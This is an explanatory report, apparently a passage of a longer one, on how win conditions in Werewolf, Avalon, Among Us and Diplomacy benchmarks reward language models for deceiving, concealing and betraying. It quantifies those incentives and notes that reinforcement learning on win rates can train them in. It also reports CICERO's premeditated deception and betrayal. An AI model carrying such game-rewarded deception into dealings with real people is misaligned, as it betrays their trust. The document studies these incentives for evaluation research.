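# Win conditions in social deduction and Diplomacy benchmarks, and what they reward in language models

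## The games, their rules for winning, and how language models play them

Werewolf, Avalon, Among Us and Diplomacy are games in which players talk to each other and then vote or move. The first three are social deduction games, in which a few players hold secret roles and the others try to work out who they are. Diplomacy has no secret roles, but its players negotiate in private and may break any promise. Since about 2022, researchers have used these games to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and more recently to train them.

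Each game has a win condition, the rule that decides which player or team has won when the game ends. For some players, that condition is very hard to meet honestly. For example, villagers vote out a werewolf who admits to being one, so a model that wins often as a werewolf has probably been good at deception. Deception here means causing, or trying to cause, another player to believe something the speaker thinks is false. Three separate questions depend on details of the rules: whether the rules reward deception, what a high score is evidence of, and what a model learns when developers train it on the score.

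### Werewolf

Werewolf began as Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff invented in the mid-1980s as a psychology student at Moscow State University. Andrew Plotkin added the werewolves in 1997. The werewolves know one another and win by staying undetected, while the villagers, who outnumber them, know only their own roles. The werewolves are the hidden side and the villagers are the majority side, and these terms also fit the teams in Avalon and Among Us.

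Play alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves secretly choose a player to kill. By day the survivors learn who died, argue about who did it, and vote to exile someone. The village wins once it has exiled every werewolf. The werewolves win at parity, when they equal the remaining villagers in number, because the villagers can no longer outvote them.

Werewolf has many variants. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a public platform where models play each other, uses eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Seer learns the role of one player they choose, and the Doctor chooses one player to protect from the werewolves. The Doctor may not choose themselves, or the same player two nights running. The moderator reveals the role of everyone who dies or is exiled, and a tied vote removes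 nobody.

Under these rules, two wrong exiles are enough for the village to lose, unless the Doctor guesses right or a vote ties. The village starts with six players against two werewolves. If the werewolves kill a villager every night and the village exiles one of its own every day, the village shrinks to five, four, three and then two, and the game ends at the second vote.

### Avalon

Avalon is an Arthurian-themed variant of the card game The Resistance. It takes five to ten players, and no one is eliminated during the game. Several language-model studies use the six-player version, and *InMind* (2025) describes its roles. Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants are good, and Morgana and the Assassin are evil. The two evil players know each other, and Merlin knows them both. Percival knows that two particular players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. The Servants are told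 nothing about the other players' roles.

The game runs for up to five quests. For each quest, a leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and everyone votes openly on whether to send it. Each member of an approved team then hands in a card face down. Good players must play "success", and evil players may play "success" or "fail". With six players, one "fail" card makes the quest fail. The players see how many "fail" cards were played, but not who played them. In the published six-player rules, the third and fifth quests need a team of four, which is exactly the number of good players, so misjudging one person is enough to put an evil player on the team.

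The evil side wins if three quests fail, and the good side wins if three succeed, unless the Assassin can then identify Merlin, in which case evil wins. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) states this exception in its standard form. A blind guess among the four good players is right a quarter of the time. Merlin therefore has to steer the good side without showing how much he knows, which is unusual for a member of the majority side.

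Researchers sometimes change a game's published rules. In the published version of Avalon, the evil side wins immediately if five teams in a row are rejected. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) describes a version in which the leader instead appoints a team after the fifth round of discussion. This removes one of the evil side's ways to win, so two Avalon win rates may come from games with different win conditions.

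### Among Us

Among Us is an online video game released by the American studio Innersloth in 2018. Most players are crewmates on a spaceship or a base, and a few are impostors. Crewmates walk around the map finishing small chores called tasks. Impostors pretend to do tasks, sabotage equipment, and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. In the standard game, players talk only in meetings, which start when someone finds a body or presses the emergency button. The survivors then discuss what they saw and vote on whether to eject someone.

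Crewmates win by ejecting every impostor or by finishing all the tasks, which they can do without identifying anyone. Impostors win at parity, as in Werewolf, or when the crew fails to repair a critical sabotage in time. Players also have physical evidence to draw on. For example, if an impostor claims to have been in the storage room, a crewmate who was there may contradict them. Versions for language models usually replace the animated map with a written description of each room and the players in it.

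### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Seven players each run a European power on a map of the continent in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and the number a player controls sets how many armies and fleets that player may keep. A player who holds 18 centres, more than half, wins outright, which players call a solo. The survivors may also agree to a draw, and often do. Twelve centres start out neutral, and players capture them within the first few turns. After that, players can gain centres only by taking them from each other.

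Diplomacy has no dice, and every unit is equally strong, so an army's attack on another army fails unless a second unit supports it. That unit may belong to a different player, so players have to negotiate, which they do in public or in private before each round of movement. Everyone then writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Players can see the whole board throughout the game, but they can hide their intentions, and no agreement is binding. For example, Germany can promise to keep its army in Munich and then order it into Burgundy. France may believe the promise, leave Burgundy empty, and learn of the German order only when all the orders are revealed.

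Players call the version with messages "full-press" and the version without them "no-press".

### How a language model takes a seat

A language model takes in and produces text, so researchers connect it to the game with software usually called a harness. Another program, the game engine, stores the state of the game, including the secret roles, and applies the rules. At each turn, the harness writes a prompt containing what the player is allowed to know. The model replies, the harness extracts an action from the reply, and the engine carries it out. After each action, the engine checks whether anyone has met the win condition.

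In the Werewolf harness of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the prompt contains the rules, the player's role, the current state of the game, a log of everything the player has observed and its earlier reasoning, and the current task, such as voting or writing a message to the group. The game engine marks who may see each event, so only the Seer receives the Seer's findings. The model responds with private reasoning, which the other players never see, and a public action, which may be a chat message, a vote or the use of a night power. This separation lets a werewolf reason about its role without revealing it to the other players. It also gives researchers a record of what the model wrote privately just before each public action, though that text may not faithfully explain why it acted as it did.

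Diplomacy is harder to describe in text because the board is large and the position of every unit matters. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), the prompt lists the neighbouring territories, nearest enemy units and nearest uncaptured supply centres for each unit the model commands. It also includes a private diary and a label for the relationship with each rival, from enemy to ally. Models first exchange messages and then submit orders in the game's standard notation, in which "A Par-Pic" moves an army from Paris to Picardy. The prompt lists every legal move, but a model may still name an impossible order or answer too late. The harness then prompts the model again and, if that fails, leaves the unit where it is. Similarly, a player in the Werewolf harness forfeits the turn after repeated failures.

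Harness designers also have to decide what to tell a model about its goal. In Game Arena's Werewolf, the prompt puts the team's victory ahead of the player's own survival, since a villager can sometimes help the team most by getting killed. In *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023), the model playing Morgana is told to pretend to be Merlin and mislead the good side. In *AvalonBench* (2023), good and evil players alike are told "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game". This instruction was probably meant to stop models from losing track of which seat they occupied, but taken literally it forbids the bluff that an evil player most needs. Lying because the prompt says to is a different finding from lying because the rules make it useful, and readers can't tell which one an experiment has produced without seeing the prompt.

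Sometimes the designers change the ending too. Full games of Diplomacy are long, so Duffy and colleagues stop their benchmark games at the year 1925 and compute a score:

Game Score = last year alive + supply centres held + (if the model won) years left before the cut-off

A model that never gets near 18 centres can still do respectably by surviving and holding territory. This objective differs from winning and may well favour a different style of play.

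### How a model learns from winning

In most of the benchmarks above, the engine records the result of each game, but the model stays the same from one game to the next. Researchers use reinforcement learning when they want the results to change the model.

A policy assigns a probability to each action a player could take in every situation it might face. When a language model plays, the model itself is the policy, and its actions are the words it writes, including its votes and orders. An episode is one run of the task, here one complete game. When the game ends, the training program gives the model a reward, a number for how well the game went. If the program gives a reward only once, at the end, for winning or losing, researchers call it a terminal reward. The program then adjusts the model so that its choices in games that went better than expected become more likely, and those in games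 that went worse become less likely. Over thousands of episodes, the policy shifts towards whatever tends to win.

If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, a policy's average reward is its probability of winning, so training on this reward directly optimizes the win rate. The reward doesn't depend on how the model wins, so a werewolf gets 1 whether it survives by lying brilliantly, by saying almost nothing, or because the villagers played badly. The reward also doesn't show which of a hundred messages led to the win, so the simplest training methods make all of them slightly more likely, including the pointless ones.

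The model needs opponents to train against, and researchers often use self-play, where copies of the model fill the other seats. The opponents then improve as the model does. But in a two-team game one copy wins whenever another loses, so the model's overall win rate against itself cannot rise, and researchers have to measure its progress against other opponents. The term "self-play" also applies more loosely to any game in which one model holds every seat, whether or not it learns anything. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single model play all eight Werewolf roles to check how balanced their rules were between the two sides.

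### Why researchers turned to games, and a short history

Games are attractive as benchmarks mainly because their rules determine who won. Many questions about a model's social abilities have no answer key, so evaluators ask human raters or another language model to grade conversations. Such judges are inconsistent, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that they tend to favour long answers and flattery. A game engine determines the winner without judging the writing. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), who present *SOCIALGYM*, a collection of 22 social games, add that outcomes computed from the rules could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Games also stay difficult for longer than a fixed set of questions, because the opponents get stronger as models do.

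*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) objects to using the result as a measure, since a player may win despite poor decisions because its teammates were strong. The objection is sound, and it applies most to team games. A verifiable result shows that a team won, but each player's share of the credit has to be inferred.

Programs played these games well before chatbots. From 2015, the AIWolf contests in Japan set rule-based programs against each other at Werewolf, mostly using a small formal vocabulary instead of free conversation. In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, which played full-press Diplomacy with people at a human level. The first wave of studies with general-purpose language models came in 2023, when Xu and colleagues had models play Werewolf among themselves and four of the five Avalon papers named above (all but *InMind*) appeared in October and November. Werewolf Arena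 followed in 2024. By 2025, the field was moving from single experiments towards standing competitions and shared collections of games, including TextArena, the MindGames contest at the NeurIPS conference, and the Diplomacy harness of Duffy and colleagues. That year, Song and colleagues instead built their test from televised Werewolf games between human players, arguing that models left to play each other produce stiff, formulaic speeches. The Game Arena report, with more than 31,000 games of Werewolf, appeared in 2026, as did SOCIALGYM, which includes six hidden-role games and rates every model on both sides of each.

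## When a rule for winning pays for deception

Keeping quiet about a role, lying about it and breaking a promise are different acts, and a rule for winning may reward one but not the others. It therefore helps to define each exactly before asking how much a rule rewards deception.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A werewolf who tells the village "I am the Doctor" is lying. So is a Diplomacy player who warns France of a German attack that he has made up, even if Germany turns out to be planning one, because the definition depends on what the speaker believes.

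People can also mislead with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. A werewolf palters when it reminds the village that it voted to exile Boris, who was also a werewolf. The werewolf did cast that vote, but it gave up its partner so that it could cite the vote later. Players can also deceive without words. An impostor in Among Us that stands at a task panel doing nothing isn't lying, because it makes no statement, but it is trying to pass for a crewmate at work.

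Withholding is harder to classify. Suppose the Seer learns on the first night that Clara is a werewolf and doesn't mention it in the morning. The villagers don't know what Clara is, but nobody has given them a false belief about her. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as deception, because the Seer keeps the others from a true belief. Their critics reply that ignorance is different from error, since someone can fail to know the capital of Estonia without thinking it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* records a position in between, that deliberate withholding is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. That position suits these games best, because players withhold information all the time and only some of that withholding misleads anyone.

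Concealing a role means keeping others from working out what it is, by any of these methods. The impostor at the task panel does this by deceiving, but a player can also do it without deceiving anyone, by never mentioning their role and voting sensibly.

In honest persuasion, a player believes both the conclusion they argue for and the reasons they give. Their motive can still be selfish. Germany, wanting French help, may point out to France that Russia's growing fleet threatens them both. Since honest persuasion and deception both change what other players do, a measure of influence doesn't distinguish between them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Diplomacy, counts a message as persuasive when the recipient drops their planned orders and does what the sender asked, so successful lies and good advice both count.

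Deception covers lies, misleading truths, pretence, and silence when the player is relying on it to produce a false belief. In ordinary usage, someone has deceived you only if you end up believing something false. The definition used here also includes attempts, because a game log records what a werewolf said but not what the villagers concluded from it.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs of its own. Deception is easier to identify in hidden-role games than in Diplomacy. The prompt in a hidden-role game tells the model its role, so a model that claims a different one contradicts information it was given. In Diplomacy, the question is usually what a player intended.

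### Promises and betrayal

Betrayal means breaking a promise to another player, even a sincere one. Whether the promise was a lie is a separate question. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) argues that a promise is a lie if the speaker, when making it, intends not to keep it or believes that they won't. His example of the second case is a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and means to try, but thinks the damage is almost certainly too bad. Marsili counts this as a lie, though not a typical one. He also had ordinary English speakers (166 in the first experiment) read short stories about a promise and say whether the character had lied. He reports that his definition predicted their answers and the rival definitions did not.

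A player can therefore betray an ally without having lied. Germany might promise France in spring to stay out of Burgundy, mean it, and invade in autumn. If Germany instead makes the promise while planning to invade, but calls off the invasion because Russia attacks, it has lied without betraying anyone. Park and colleagues draw much the same distinction between premeditated deception and later betrayal, and report both in the games of Meta's CICERO. Breaking a promise can be wrong even if the promise was sincere. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two common explanations of why it is wrong, one based on the rules of a social practice and the other on the disappointed expectations of the person who relied on the promise, and both apply to sincere promises.

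Broken promises are much easier to find in a log than insincere ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues compare the action a player agreed to with the orders that player finally submitted:

broken commitment = 1 if the promised action is missing from the final orders, and 0 otherwise

A broken commitment could be an honest mistake, though a player who claims to have mistyped an order may be lying to cover up a deliberate breach. The count of broken commitments can therefore include mistakes, and it misses every insincere promise that the player ended up keeping.

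### Measuring the incentive

The incentive for deception is the expected score of the best policy that may deceive, minus the expected score of the best policy that may not:

incentive = best expected score with deception allowed − best expected score without it

The score can be a chance of winning or a share of the points. The difference is never negative, because a player who is free to deceive can still choose to be honest. It is zero when honest play scores just as well.

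This definition holds the other players' policies fixed, but players who expect lies stop listening. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) examines what happens when players adjust, using a standard family of games in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose aims differ somewhat from the sender's. Being able to lie leaves both of them worse off on average than if the receiver simply knew the truth. Werewolves and villagers can't both end up worse off, since whatever one side loses the other wins, but two Diplomacy allies can, because they could both gain at the expense of the other five players if they were able to trust each other.

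One also has to decide what an honest player may do. In the honest baseline here, players may keep quiet but may not try to create false beliefs. This is similar to one of the two kinds of model that most theoretical work on communication uses, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In that kind, speakers may withhold information but may not lie. Sobel's definition of deception is stricter. He counts a message as deceptive if the sender had another message available that would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, so holding back a fact can be deceptive too.

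The choice of baseline makes a big difference early in a game of Werewolf. Suppose seven players are alive on the first day and there is no evidence against anyone. A werewolf that attracts no more suspicion than the others has a one in seven chance of being exiled, while a werewolf that confesses is certain to be. Almost everything the werewolf achieves afterwards therefore counts as a gain from deception if honesty requires a confession, but much less of it does if an honest werewolf may stay silent.

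### A werewolf and two villagers

Suppose three players are left: a werewolf, a Seer who has identified it, and an ordinary villager. The Seer announces the result. If the werewolf doesn't contest this, the other two vote it out, so it wins 0% of the time. If it instead claims to be the Seer and accuses the real Seer of being the werewolf, the two vote against each other and the villager decides. A villager who can't tell them apart exiles the real Seer half the time, and the werewolf then wins because one werewolf and one villager remain, and equal numbers count as a werewolf win. Lying therefore raises the werewolf's chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

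The figure is 50% because the villager can't tell the two apart. If the Seer had named another werewolf earlier and the moderator's reveal had confirmed it, the villager would have good reason to trust the Seer, and the incentive might fall close to zero.

In this example the werewolf gains its 50 points without anyone necessarily believing anything false. The villager may simply be unsure. On the traditional definition that would be a failed attempt at deception, which seems wrong for a move that wins half the games. Sobel's definition handles it better. In his notation, a message *m* is deceptive if there is an alternative message *n* such that

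μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here μ(· | m) gives the listener's probabilities after hearing *m*, *p* is less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance. The alternative *n* must leave the truth some chance. If the werewolf confessed, the villager would be certain of the truth. After the false claim, the villager gives the truth a 50% chance. This is an equal mix of the beliefs a confession would produce and a completely wrong belief, so *p* is one half.

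The werewolf may not need to lie. It could truthfully say, "You have only her word for it, and a werewolf would say the same thing." If this worked as well as the false claim, a ban on lying would not hurt the werewolf, but a ban on deception would still take 50 points from it, so counting only false statements would miss the whole effect.

### Merlin's problem

A five-player game of Avalon has three good players and two evil ones. If Merlin openly names the evil players, the good side should have little trouble with its quests, but the Assassin then names Merlin and evil wins. If Merlin is indistinguishable from the other two good players, a random guess finds him one time in three. Good's chance of winning is

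chance of three successful quests × chance that the Assassin guesses wrong

In Avalon, the assassin has no chance of missing a Merlin who plays openly, but a two-thirds chance of missing one who stays hidden. The good side therefore wins more often with a hidden Merlin, even if it loses some quests by hiding him. The rules reward concealment by the majority as well as by the hidden side.

Merlin can hide just by being unhelpful, so it is harder to tell how much of the reward for hiding is an incentive for deception. In an invented example, a Merlin who gives nothing away leaves the good side with a 40% chance of completing its quests and, once the assassin has guessed, about a 27% chance of winning. If he passes off what he knows as hunches ("he hesitated before he voted") and stays just as well hidden, the quests might succeed 60% of the time, and good wins 40% of games. An open Merlin would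 always be identified and lose, so hiding adds 40 points to the win rate. Deception accounts for only 13 of them, because an honest Merlin could have gained the other 27 by keeping quiet.

Merlin's teammates can deceive as well. A Servant who acts as if he knows more than he does may draw the Assassin's guess away from Merlin.

### What a stab is worth in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players call a betrayal a stab, and its value depends heavily on how the organisers score a draw. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes the two most common systems. Under draw-size scoring, the survivors split the points equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, each player's share depends on the number of supply centres, *C*, that they hold:

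share of player i = Cᵢ² / (sum of C² over all players)

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) reports that the popular site webDiplomacy uses both systems, and that under either one a player who reaches 18 centres gets all the points. Research on Diplomacy programs has mostly used sum of squares. *DipLLM* (2025), which trains a language model to play, still reports that score, along with how often the model won, led, survived or lost all its centres.

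Suppose three players remain, with 12, 11 and 11 centres, and the leader takes two from an ally just before the game ends in a draw, making the count 14, 9 and 11. Under sum-of-squares scoring, this betrayal raises the leader's share from 37.3% (144/386) to 49.2% (196/398). Under draw-size scoring, the leader gets one third either way.

Now suppose the position is 17/9/8 and a stab would bring the leader to 18. Under sum of squares, the leader already has 66.6%, so winning outright adds about 33 points. Under draw-size scoring, which gave no points for the earlier stab, winning adds about 67, twice as much as under sum of squares.

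Tournament organisers have invented many other systems, which World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* sorts by whether they reward draws, rank or centre count. *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, the rules of one such event, gives large centre counts less weight than plain squaring does by replacing C² with C² + 4C + 16. It also includes eliminated players in the sum and gives 75 points for an outright win. The table compares the three systems and adds a position in which the leader can eliminate a player who is down to one centre.

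| Leader's move | Draw-size | Sum of squares | Softened squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/11/11 to 14/9/11 | 33.3 to 33.3 (0) | 37.3 to 49.2 (+11.9) | 32.8 to 41.5 (+8.7) |
| 14/12/7/1 to 15/12/7 | 25.0 to 33.3 (+8.3) | 50.3 to 53.8 (+3.6) | 42.0 to 45.2 (+3.2) |
| 17/9/8 to 18 centres | 33.3 to 100 (+66.7) | 66.6 to 100 (+33.4) | 54.7 to 75 (+20.3) |

Draw-size scoring gives players a reason to eliminate the weakest survivor, because a smaller draw means a bigger share for everyone left. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on a Diplomacy hobby blog, calls this draw-whittling. It also reports that players rarely break alliances to try for an outright win under this system. That report is one experienced player's impression rather than a count of games, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A player who risks a certain three-way draw on an all-or-nothing attempt to win must succeed more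 than a third of the time to gain on average, which is difficult from 12 centres.

Systems that reward rank can make a single centre very valuable. Under C-Diplo, which *Tournament Scoring* also describes, a player in a drawn game gets 1 point for taking part, 1 for each centre, and a bonus of 38 for holding the most centres or 14 for holding the second most. With centres split 13/12/9, the second player has 27 points. Taking one centre from the leader puts that player first, with 52. Under sum of squares, the same capture adds about 6 points, even though the blog criticises that system for exaggerating small gaps between players.

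Small details in a scoring formula can matter just as much. If a benchmark used sum of squares but left out the clause about 18 centres, going from 17/9/8 to 18/8/8 would add 5 points instead of 33. The benchmark of Duffy and colleagues also adds little for a win, because its bonus for an early win only makes up for the years not played. A model that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores one point more than a model that holds 17 centres until the cut-off in 1925.

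All of these figures depend on the assumptions that nobody has time to retaliate and that the attack worked because the victim trusted a promise. If the leader could have taken the two centres even from an ally who expected the attack, the gain is an incentive to attack, not to deceive.

When three players hold 12, 11 and 11 supply centers, Diplomacy rewards betrayal under one scoring system but not under another. The incentive to deceive depends on the position, the role and the scoring rule, so you can infer very little about it from the choice of game alone.

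### Hard cases

A Seer who says nothing on the first day is withholding information, usually to avoid being the werewolves' next victim. If another player asks directly and the Seer replies "I'm just a villager", the Seer is lying, and misleads teammates as well as werewolves. The lie adds nothing if villagers often refuse to discuss their roles, but it may help a great deal if only Seers refuse, because a refusal would then reveal the Seer.

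A villager might also tell Clara "I think it's you" without suspecting her, to see how she reacts. He wants her to believe that he suspects her. The traditional definition of lying fits this awkwardly, because he doesn't need her to believe that she is a werewolf, and she knows her own role anyway. Some philosophers have widened that definition to include false impressions of the speaker's own beliefs. This report's definition of deception covers the case even if his purpose is to find a werewolf, because he is trying to give Clara a belief about him that he knows is false. If her reaction helps the village vote correctly, even an ordinary villager has an incentive to deceive.

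The hardest case is a promise dropped when circumstances change. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a Germany that agrees with England to move into Sweden, then moves to Denmark instead to defend against France, without telling England. They count this as deception because England may act on the old agreement, even though Germany may not have intended to deceive. That is reasonable for a program that has to classify thousands of messages, but it is broader than the definition used here. Germany broke its promise, so this is betrayal. It was also deception if Germany changed its plan while there was still time to write and kept quiet so that England would go on believing the old one. If Germany changed its mind after the last message, it had no chance to correct England's belief. The final orders alone can't separate these two cases, but a log of when each player settled on its orders could.

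### Playing the same people again

The calculations so far treat each game as the last one. When players meet repeatedly and remember each other, a stab can also lower the player's later scores, because former victims may refuse to cooperate. Suppose a stab gains 11.9 points now, but the lost trust takes 3 points off the player's score in every later game with the same people. After four more games the player has lost 12 points and would have done better to keep the promise. In general, a stab that gains *g* points now and loses *c* points in each of *n* later games raises the player's total only when *g* is greater than *n* × *c*.

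The same thing happens within a long game of Diplomacy, where a player who stabs an ally in 1903 may need another ally in 1905. This deterrent disappears as the end approaches. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* recommends capping the score for centres at 18, partly because its author had seen winning players collect five or six extra centres on the last move with another player's help. Those players were colluding, not betraying anyone, but the last move suits a stab equally well because nobody can respond to it.

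Reputation works differently in Werewolf, because the roles change from game to game and everyone expects werewolves to lie. A werewolf who says "I'm a villager" probably loses little trust in the next game. But the claim also gains the werewolf little, because a player with any role would make it. Sobel points out that a listener whose beliefs don't depend on a message can't be deceived by it. Experience with the same opponents mostly makes routine lies useless, which lowers the incentive to lie even if no one punishes the liar.

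A good reputation can also raise the value of a single betrayal. An ally who has seen a player keep every promise for ten games is more likely to leave a border undefended in the eleventh. If a harness starts each game with an empty log and unnamed opponents, players carry no reputation between games, so future games don't reduce the incentive to deceive.

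## What moves a win rate: rules, roles, opponents and errors

The incentive for deception is measured by comparing two scores in the same position. A published win rate averages over many positions, roles and opponents, and can be high or low for reasons unrelated to how well the players lied or reasoned.

### What chance alone gives

Suppose three players are left, one of them a werewolf, and they exile someone at random. They hit the werewolf a third of the time. Otherwise the werewolf faces a single villager and wins. The village therefore wins 1/3 of these games without anyone having said a word. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, extends this to larger groups. A lone werewolf has to survive every vote, and two players leave between one vote and the next (one exiled, one killed), so with an odd number of players *n*

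werewolf's chance = (n − 1)/n × (n − 3)/(n − 2) × … × 2/3

With five players at the start, this is 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, so the village wins 7/15 of games, or about 47%. With seven, the village wins 54%.

With an even number of players, a lone werewolf's chance of winning depends on how the game ends when only the werewolf and one villager remain. In Migdał's main version, they vote and a coin toss breaks the tie, so a werewolf among four players wins 3/8 of the time. Under the parity rule, which most benchmarks use, the werewolf wins outright at that point, and the chance doubles to 3/4. With three or five players, the chance is the same under both rules.

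Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove in *Mafia* that a village with no Seer can do no better than vote at random against werewolves who play well. As long as the villagers are in the majority, they can force a random exile by having everyone announce a number at the same moment and using the total to pick the victim. The werewolves can also force one by behaving exactly as villagers do. In this idealised game, a village that wins more often over many games than random voting would predict must have noticed something the werewolves gave away, and werewolves that win more often than predicted must have got villagers to vote worse than at random.

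Braverman and colleagues also found that, without detectives (their name for Seers), the number of mafia members that makes a game fair grows only with the square root of the number of players. In their simulations, the two sides were evenly matched with about 0.643 × √R mafia members among *R* players, or about 6 in 100 and 64 in 10,000. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) confirms the square-root pattern with tighter bounds.

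With a single detective in the game, the mafia instead needs a fixed share of the whole group to stand a chance. In the proof, the detective's most valuable discovery is which players are innocent. The detective secretly sends the confirmed citizens a list of each other's names, then asks the group to eliminate him, which proves that the list was genuine. The citizens on the list can then coordinate their votes as the mafia does. These theorems concern large groups, but they suggest that adding or removing one role can matter more than adding several ordinary players.

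The same arithmetic gives a baseline for the eight-player game in Game Arena if we leave out the Seer and the Doctor. After the first night, two werewolves face five villagers. The first vote eliminates a villager with probability 5/7. After the next night, two werewolves then face three villagers and win with probability 13/15. If the first vote eliminates a werewolf instead, the other one faces four villagers after the next night and wins with probability 8/15.

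werewolves' chance = 5/7 × 13/15 + 2/7 × 8/15 = 27/35

The village wins the remaining 8/35, or 23%, so a village that wins half its games under these rules is doing far better than chance.

### Four sets of rules for one model

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how much the rules matter before they ranked any models. They put one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in all eight seats and ran 500 games under each of four rule sets. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

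| Rule set | First to speak and vote | Tied vote | Doctor may protect self | Doctor may repeat a choice | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Random victim | Yes | Yes | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | Random | Random victim | No | Yes | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Fixed order | Fixed | No victim | No | Yes | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Balanced | Rotates | No victim | No | No | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

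The changes were meant to remove a strategy that made the standard game too easy for the village. The Seer announces their role on the first day, and the Doctor protects the Seer every night. The werewolves can't kill the Seer unless they first find and kill the Doctor, whose role stays secret. The Seer checks one more player each night and reports the result each morning, so the werewolves are soon exposed, however well they talk. The ban on repeated protection lets the werewolves kill the Seer by the second night after the announcement.

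The paper credits the full set of changes with breaking this strategy, but the table gives only weak support for that. The ban on repeated protection, the change aimed most directly at the strategy, was added in the last step, along with the rotating order. That step lowered the village's win rate by 3.9 points, which is small enough to be noise with 500 games per rule set. The biggest drop, 11.8 points, came when the designers introduced a fixed speaking order and stopped removing anyone after a tied vote. A village removes werewolves only by exiling them, so a day without an exile probably hurts it, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the tie rule from that of the speaking order.

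Whatever the cause, the village's win rate fell by 17 points after a few edits to the rules, with the same model playing both sides. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that the rates would differ with another model, so "balanced" here means close to balanced for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Six seats against two

Six of the eight seats belong to the village, so when the village wins, three quarters of the players win. If seats are random and the village wins a share *v* of games, an average model's overall win rate is

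¾ × v + ¼ × (1 − v)

At the self-play rates above, this comes to 61.7% under the standard rules and 53.4% under the balanced ones, so a model that wins more than 60% of its games under the standard rules could be only average.

The number of seats for each role also affects how much each skill counts. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, the post that announced the benchmark, that success involves playing both the truth-seeker and the deceiver. A plain win rate gives these two parts very different weights, because a model is a werewolf in only a quarter of its games. A model that wins 20 percentage points more often than average as a werewolf therefore gains only 5 points overall. A model that is 7 points better than average in the village seats, and average as a werewolf, gains 5.25 points and ranks higher. The overall win rate in this game is therefore a poor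 measure of how well a model deceives. SOCIALGYM avoids this problem by rating each side separately.

Chance in role assignment also affects a model's win rate. If an average model plays 100 games under the standard rules and happens to be a werewolf in 35 of them instead of 25, its expected win rate falls from 61.7% to 57.0%, even though it plays equally well. Under the balanced rules, the same change in roles lowers its expected win rate by only 1.3 points.

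### Elo and its limits

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%, and a model with a 100-point lead has one of 64%. After a set of games, a program finds the ratings that best fit the results. Only the differences between ratings affect the expected win rates, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest model's rating to zero.

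The formula does not account for roles or teammates. Applying it to Werewolf meant counting one model as beating another whenever the first was on the winning team and the second on the losing one. If the rules favour the village, a strong model playing a werewolf will often be counted as losing to weak models playing villagers. A weak model can also win because its teammates are strong. Assigning roles and teams at random makes these errors cancel out over thousands of games, but they may not cancel out in a small study or one with uneven assignments.

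The other players also narrow the rating gaps between models. In Game Arena's chess, Gemini 3 Pro rates 800 points above OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which implies that it would win about 99% of the time. In Werewolf, the gap between the same two models is 151 points, which implies about 70%. Each model holds only one of the eight seats in Werewolf, and the other players strongly affect who wins, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the two models are closer in social skill than in chess.

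Elo also has the weakness of measuring performance against the average of whatever is in the data. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, showed the effect by simulating a chatbot leaderboard and repeatedly adding a new model designed to get the top rating. Under Elo, successive models specialised in whichever skill the original prompts tested most and neglected the others. Similarly, if half the opponents in a game are near-copies of one gullible model, a player that has learned to fool that model will rate highly. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, describe the same distortion and propose a rating that copies cannot shift and that works for games with any number of players.

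### Game-theoretic evaluation, step by step

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted their main Werewolf ranking from a method by Liu and colleagues that treats evaluation as a game. In the original game, one player chooses test prompts and two others choose models. The Werewolf version replaces the prompts with roles.

1. For each model and role, divide wins by games played. This gives a win rate, *v*(model, role).
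2. Set up a game with three imaginary players. One picks a role, and the other two each pick a model, A and B.
3. Pay the player who picked A the difference in win rates, *v*(A, role) − *v*(B, role), and pay the player who picked B the negative of that. Pay the role player the size of the difference, whichever way it goes.
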